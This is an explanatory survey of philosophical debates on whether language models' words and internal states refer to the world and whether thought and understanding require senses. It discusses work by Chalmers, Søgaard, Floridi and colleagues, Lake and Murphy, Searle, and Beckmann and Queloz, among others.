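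*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) distinguishes whether a mechanism contributes to a system's success now from whether training kept it for that reason. The paper examines an agent in a simple grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both cases, it finds evidence that the mechanism currently contributes but cannot establish why training retained it. Similarly, editing the internal board in the Othello experiments shows that the model uses it, but not why training preserved it.

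The theory also implies that two models with identical weights can differ in whether their internal states are grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that a model trained only to predict text ends up, by coincidence, with exactly the same weights as a model also trained on human preferences. The two would give the same answers with the same probabilities, but any internal states that owe their grounding to the preference training would be grounded only in the second model. They accept this result, as they do for a randomly created duplicate, their version of Swampman. Someone who thinks that meaning should explain what a system does will find it hard to accept.

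Even if a state has a function involving the world, it may not represent what we expect. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may categorize the world differently from people, because their training rewards different things. A state that is active whenever a text mentions water might stand for something that no human word names. The word "water" in the model's output could still refer to water through its history of use, so the word and the internal state could stand for different things.

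### Recovering reference from shared structure

In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), Anders Søgaard argues that what words refer to can probably be learned from text alone. His argument does not depend on intentions or functions. The world is much the same for speakers of different languages, so concepts occur together in similar patterns across languages. These patterns are also similar across text and images. A learner could therefore match words with images by comparing the two patterns, without anyone pointing to an object and naming it.

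Suppose a model's vectors for three words are these distances apart, and a separate system's vectors for three unlabelled groups of pictures have distances on another scale:

| Words | Distance | Pictures | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lion and zebra | 1 | X and Y | 10 |
| zebra and penguin | 2 | Y and Z | 20 |
| lion and penguin | 3 | X and Z | 30 |

The only matching that preserves the order of the distances is X with the lion, Y with the zebra and Z with the penguin. Real data are much noisier, but experiments that matched words with images in this way have had some success on small sets of categories.

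This is a good reply to the claim that text contains no information about reference, but it is weaker as an account of what reference is. Until somebody supplies the pictures, the model has a structure that could be matched with the world but has not been. Twin Earth is also a problem, because pictures of H₂O and XYZ would look the same and have the same relations to everything else. Matching could identify a clear liquid found in rivers but couldn't determine which liquid the word refers to.

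### Do models bypass the problem?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. People connect words to the world through perception, action and taking responsibility for what they say. A model learns from text in which people have already made these connections, and other people interpret its output.

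They represent this with two routes to a set of propositions. A person in situation *h*, with certain knowledge and a question, can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or ask a model and interpret its answer. The model's answer is sound if:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that every proposition a person takes from the model's answer is one a well-informed person could have taken from the reliable texts. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it told a customer about a refund rule that the airline did not have. In their diagram, people also have a direct arrow from experience to the world, but the model does not. They argue that images would not add one, because a digital picture is another representation that people produced.

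Floridi and colleagues describe any connection between a model's states and the world as derivative. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the connection depends on people but deny that this rules out reference, as the uranium example shows. Floridi and colleagues list reading documents among the ways a person can connect "Paris" to Paris. To deny that a model can make the connection the same way, they have to say that reading works only for someone who also has other experience or can take responsibility for a claim. Izzy tests the first option, because Izzy has almost no experience of the outside world. If Izzy's words refer, the missing arrow is not enough to rule out reference.

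A model's mistakes also don't show that its words fail to refer. Luke's only statement about Peano, for example, is false, but it is still about Peano.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, looks for a middle position. Rhee argues that in practice we judge that someone is referring to Paris from a pattern of abilities, such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and drawing sensible conclusions. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. Rhee thinks philosophers too often picture reference as a hook between one word and one object. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model could have only a derivative profile, made of numerical relations learned from the traces of human practice in text.

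A profile explains how a model selects the right Paris in a given sentence, which a chain of use does not. If reference depends on a profile, it can presumably also come in degrees, since a profile can be more or less complete. But a profile alone cannot settle what a word refers to. Luke has almost no profile for Peano and still refers to him, while speakers on Earth and Twin Earth have matching profiles but refer to different liquids. Rhee therefore keeps the chain of use and presents the profile as an addition to it.

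### A town that exists only in the prompt

Suppose a user tells a model that in the village of Venbury, the mill is north of the church and the ferry landing is east of the mill. The model correctly answers that the landing is northeast of the church. The user has just made Venbury up, so the training data never mentioned it. A second user types the same words about a real village that no other text describes.

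For an externalist, "Venbury" refers to the village when the second user writes it. When the first user writes it, it refers to nothing, or perhaps to a fictional place, since Kripke later allowed that storytellers create such things and that names can refer to them. If the model inherits reference from the user, its own use of "Venbury" also refers to the village only in the second user's conversation. But the prompts are identical, so the model's hidden states are identical too, as in the Twin Earth thought experiment, and no probe or intervention could tell the two cases apart. An internalist would say that the model understands both prompts equally well or badly, because the difference lies outside the model.

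On Russell's theory, "Venbury" is short for the description in the prompt. It refers to a town if exactly one fits, even one the first user has never heard of, which seems wrong. Understanding the description would still require acquaintance with its constituents. Harnad's approach also makes the answer depend on the other words. If "lake", "mill" and "north" are grounded, the description can ground "Venbury", as "a horse with stripes" grounds "zebra". If they are not, making the description longer won't ground the name.

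Søgaard's method has little information here for identifying the place described, because countless places have a mill north of a church. Even a perfect match would not be enough to show that the words refer to that place. Kripke argued that if a real detective turned out to have done everything Sherlock Holmes does in the stories, the name in the stories still wouldn't refer to him.

According to Floridi and colleagues, users connect the words to lakes and churches when they write the prompt and when they read the answer. The answer "northeast" is sound because a person could have worked it out from the same description. On Rhee's account, the model could have a small profile for Venbury. It can tell the town apart from another in the same prompt, accept a correction about the ferry and work out directions the user did not give.

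Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has more difficulty, because training cannot have selected a state for tracking a town that never appeared in the training data. They suggest that a model may do a kind of learning as it reads, in which the prompt selects temporary patterns of activity, but this is among the more speculative parts of their argument. A simpler answer is that training selected a general ability to track whatever a text describes. Similarly, a thermometer has the function of showing today's temperature, although its maker didn't know what that temperature would be.

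This answer leaves open what would count as an error. Suppose the second user misremembers, and the real mill is south of the church. The model then represents the layout as the prompt describes it, and repeats the user's mistake. This is a misrepresentation if the function of the model's state is to track the village, but not if its function is to track the description.

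## Whether thinking and understanding require senses

Even if a model's words refer to a real village, it may be unable to think about the village. Some critics deny that text-only models can think about anything, because they have never seen, heard or touched anything. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), the argument has three steps:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
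3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers argues that thought does not require senses, though some particular thoughts might.

### What counts as having senses

The disputed claim, which Chalmers calls the sense-thought thesis, is that a being can think only if it can sense or could in the past. On this version, someone who lost every sense could still think. A stricter version requires the capacity to sense at the time of thinking, although mental imagery would be enough.

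The thesis that thinking requires senses can apply to humans alone or to every possible thinker, and only the broader version matters for language models. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the thesis for humans but believed that angels could think without senses.

Seeing a tomato usually involves three things: information arrives from outside, the person experiences red, and the brain forms a representation that is more like a picture than a sentence. These don't always occur together. Imagining a tomato needs no input from outside, and unconscious perception involves no experience. Chalmers counts any one of the three as sensing, which makes the thesis harder to refute because a counterexample must lack all three.

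By this definition, however, a language model arguably has a sense, since it receives text from outside. If so, the argument fails at its first step. A critic could instead claim that thought requires experience or picture-like representation, but would have to explain why.

### Beings that only think

A pure thinker is a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no imagery. If such a being is possible, the sense-thought thesis is false. The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would affirm that he exists without affirming that he has a body. The man is close to a pure thinker but not quite one, because he still has the capacity to see and might feel the position of his limbs.

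Chalmers knows of no human pure thinker and doubts that a person born without any senses would learn to think. Chalmers's main example is therefore an artificial system that has no input and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about such a system seems contradictory, and Chalmers holds that what we can conceive is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.

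A discovery about the nature of thought would be one such reason. According to several theories, thought depends on the senses, the surroundings or the body. Each theory has a weak and a strong form.

| Theory | Weak form | Strong form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept empiricism | Some concepts, such as "red", consist partly of sensory experience or representation | All concepts do, even "two" |
| Externalism | Some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, depend partly on the thinker's surroundings | All thoughts do |
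| Embodiment | Some thinking consists partly of processes involving the body | All thinking does |

Chalmers finds only the weak forms of these views plausible, and those don't rule out pure thinkers. Psychologists mostly agree that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations, with the strongest evidence for non-sensory ones in abstract areas like mathematics. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who defends strong concept empiricism for humans, allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis. The Twin Earth thought experiment supports externalism about "water" by showing that the word could refer to a different liquid elsewhere, but a similar case is hard to construct for "two".

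Chalmers admits that these arguments are inconclusive. Before chemistry, people could have conceived of water that was not H₂O, so something we can conceive may turn out to be impossible. The example also assumes that the system thinks, but a pocket calculator can add one and one without judging anything. At most, the example shows that a lack of senses does not prevent thought, not that any actual machine thinks.

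### What a being without senses could think about

A pure thinker could have thoughts about logic, mathematics, causes and itself, such as "I think, therefore I am" or "Something causes my thoughts". It could also consider scientific hypotheses about how unknown quantities affect each other. But it could not fully grasp the concepts "red", "loud" or "painful", or perhaps concepts of bodily action like dancing. It might understand the mathematics of space without understanding space as people perceive it. Thinking about Barack Obama arguably requires some connection to him, which a pure thinker would lack.

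Language can supply that connection. Chalmers imagines a pure thinker that also exchanges text with people. After reading sentences like "Obama is from Hawaii", it could think about Obama, just as people can think about someone they have only read about. It could also learn history and science from what others tell it. But it would understand "red" only partially, relying on people who can see.

Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses is not a good enough reason to deny that language models think. He concedes that text-only models, if they do think, may have an incomplete grasp of sensory concepts. The concession is significant because everyday situations are full of things that people know by sight and touch.

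### Knowing what a knife is

In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020), a word's meaning comes from a concept that connects it to perception, action, goals and the rest of a person's knowledge. Lake and Murphy list five things that knowing a word allows people to do:

- describe what they see, for example by saying that a knife is dirty
- choose words to suit their goals, such as asking for a knife to cut the butter
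- follow instructions, such as picking up the knife carefully
- understand new combinations of words, such as "apartment dog"
- change their beliefs, for example by learning that knives go on the right of the plate.

In a text-only model, "knife" is connected only to other words, such as "blade" and "sharp", as in Harnad's dictionary. When Lake and Murphy asked GPT-2 to continue "Pick up the knife", it suggested putting the knife in a pocket if the blade was still on. They also had BERT classify 31 animals as birds, insects, mammals or fish. It classified "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird, and across all the animals it was right 77.4% of the time when the sentence used the plural but only 54.8% of the time when it used the singular.

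Adding images did not solve the problem. Lake and Murphy took an image-recognition system that identified ordinary umbrellas perfectly and tested it on photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. The median rank of "umbrella" was 181 out of 1,000 possible labels. They concluded that the system had not learned what umbrellas are for, which images do not show directly. This suggests that the system was not missing sensory input, since the purpose of an umbrella is easy to explain in words.

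Lake and Murphy do not require a model to have eyes or hands either, only representations good enough to describe the world or guide action if someone connected it to a camera or a robot. Chalmers cites later work in which the representations of text-only models could guide actions after only brief training. Current models also classify animals correctly and describe unusual pictures well, so the BERT and GPT-2 examples are now mainly of historical interest.

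The requirement about goals is harder to assess. Lake and Murphy argue that people choose words to express what they want, while a language model only predicts which words come next. Developers also train many current models to complete tasks, which gives the models something like goals. Whether they want anything is debatable, and connecting them to a camera would not settle the question.

### What language leaves out

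A more general objection is that language is the wrong medium for much of what people know. Browning and LeCun argued in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that language is good at describing separate objects and their relations but bad at describing irregular shapes, brushwork or the movements needed to surf. Reading a score is different from hearing the music, and neither gives someone the skill to play it. They compared language models to students who have learned a subject's jargon but don't know what they are talking about. In their view, more text would never be enough to produce human-like intelligence.

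One of their examples is a model that can explain long division but cannot do it. Current models can do it, but LeCun still holds the general view. He told an audience in April 2026 that human-like intelligence would require something other than large language models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

Chalmers points out that a digital image can be written out as text, so text can contain everything the image does. If a text-only model and a model with image input had the same information and were powerful enough, they should do about equally well on written questions. The text-only and image versions of GPT-4 got similar scores on most exams.

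This shows that text can in principle contain visual information, but people rarely describe a scene in that much detail. Browning and LeCun may therefore be right about the text that models actually learn from. Exams also measure only what someone can put into words. A model could answer every question about surfing and still be unable to control a body on a surfboard.

### The Chinese room

All of these critics think that more contact with the world would help. John Searle was more pessimistic. In his Chinese room argument, published in 1980, he imagined being locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he does not understand. He uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back, and his answers seem to come from a native speaker. He still doesn't understand Chinese, although he has done everything a computer running the same program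 would do. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

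Defenders of the systems reply can say that the memorised program is a separate system from the person running it. If someone asked in Chinese about the person's childhood, the program's answers might have nothing to do with the person's memories. Searle's thought experiment therefore leaves open whether the system understands, and so does the systems reply.

Others suggested connecting the program to a robot's cameras and motors. Searle replied that the person in the room would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some of them came from a camera. If he was right, giving a language model senses would not help it understand. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that Harnad used the Chinese room to challenge the idea that symbols carry meaning on their own. Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed connecting the symbols to the senses as a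 solution.

Searle's argument is also meant to apply to any program, however it works. In his view, a rulebook that kept a perfect record of the key and the chest would no more produce understanding than a giant list of replies would. So only someone who already rejects his conclusion can treat evidence about a model's internal states as evidence of understanding.

### What Mary does not know

The philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary separates facts about a situation from what it is like to experience it. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision, but she has never seen a colour. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red.

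Jackson originally concluded that some facts about experience are not physical facts. Others replied that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining red, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. On these views too, seeing red changes something for her.

Before she leaves, Mary can know that a tomato is red, probably ripe, and closer in colour to an orange than to a lime. People blind from birth also know a lot about how colours relate to each other. Similarly, a language model could know from a story that the chest is empty without knowing what the old key feels like.

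Chalmers suggests that a perfect reasoner in Mary's position could already answer every question about red, so seeing the tomato would at most make her answer faster. If so, a written test cannot show whether a model knows what red looks like. The model might fail because it lacks information or reasons poorly, and it might pass using facts alone.

Mary also has far more experience than a text-only model, because she can see shapes and touch things. Images might not give a model what Mary gains, because they reach it as numbers, just as text does, and nobody knows whether it experiences anything. Chalmers leaves this open but leans towards thinking that if models can have sensory representations at all, a text-only model could have them when it processes an image written out as text.

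### Three kinds of understanding

Researchers can look inside a model for evidence of some kinds of understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge should have an internal state that responds to the bridge's name, to "the colored bridge in SF" and to descriptions in other languages. The state should respond much less to other bridges, and changing it should affect what the model says about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers found an internal pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that met these conditions.

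A model can connect different descriptions of the bridge without access to the bridge itself, but it needs images or something equivalent to connect those descriptions with how the bridge looks. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted images as input, and the same pattern responded to pictures of the bridge, so this example doesn't show how much a model can learn from text alone.

A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and tracks changes in those facts. Researchers can test for this understanding with probes and edits, as they did with Othello-GPT. In a version trained on expert games, the state of squares far from a move also affected the model's prediction. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a sign that the model used the whole board position. The language models that seemed to work out a box's contents only when asked are a weaker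 example of this understanding.

This level requires information about the situation, but that information can come from testimony. If somebody moves the key and the text doesn't mention it, a camera might reveal the change, but the model would get the key's location wrong, as would a person who had only the text. Direct access to the situation therefore helps a system notice omissions and check whether a description is true, but the system doesn't need it to understand an accurate description.

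Principled understanding connects many facts through a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of it is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum that reaches it, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first, the model memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

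The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. In a simplified form, it scored each possible answer c to a + b as follows:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The right answer always scores 1, but with only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost 1. The model therefore added up the scores for five values of k. The table shows why this works, using two example values of k.

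| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 20 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Success on new sums is some evidence that a model has learned a rule. To get stronger evidence, the researchers switched off the parts of the network that applied the rule and, in a separate test, switched off everything else. This let them track how the rule replaced memorisation during training.

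Arithmetic requires no access to physical situations, so it is the easiest case for the claim that understanding needs no senses. Physical principles are harder to learn from observations alone. For example, the transformer trained on orbits predicted the planets' positions, apparently without learning Newton's law. Experiments can help separate causes from coincidences, but a model could be trained on descriptions of experiments that people have carried out.

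Beckmann and Queloz add that a model usually combines such mechanisms with cruder ones. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, while others work out its last digit. In other studies, researchers found a mechanism for judging whether a conclusion follows logically, but information about whether the statements were plausible could override it. A model may therefore have the right principle and still fail to apply it.

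Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness will not accept any of this as evidence of understanding. But the three levels involve a more limited claim that experiments can test, and they explain why one system can understand arithmetic well, a story partly, and the look of a tomato hardly at all.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system needs contact with something outside its symbols, but that this need not be the physical world. They define intelligence as the possession of four abilities:

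| Ability | Does it need grounding? | Why? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having goals | Yes | Something outside the symbols must make some outcomes better than others |
| Predicting | No | Patterns in the data are enough |
| Understanding causes | Yes | The system must act and see what changes |
| Learning from experience | Yes | The system needs feedback on how well it did |

They argue that none of these requires a body, because a digital environment with consistent rules can provide the feedback. They imagine a language model whose goal is to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells software and data processing, finds out which work pays best and adjusts its plans. A human helps with money transfers and identity checks, but all the ideas come from the model.

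Ma and Narayanan disagree with Chalmers less than it appears. Their agent receives information from its surroundings, so it has a sense under Chalmers's broad definition. Chalmers's arithmetical thinker has no input, but Ma and Narayanan might deny that it is intelligent without denying that it thinks.

They also suggest that interaction solves the problem the Chinese room raises. Searle would answer that the results of an action are just more symbols to the person in the room. Interaction can explain how a system learns which of its actions cause which results, but it doesn't refute Searle's claim that no program is enough for understanding.

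The conclusion also depends heavily on Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence, as they acknowledge. They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but they don't count such intuition as part of intelligence. An agent could therefore meet their definition by running a successful online business, even if it couldn't judge whether a stack of boxes was about to fall. Written descriptions might teach the agent a good deal about when boxes fall, but Ma and Narayanan's argument doesn't show whether that would be enough for it to make this judgment.
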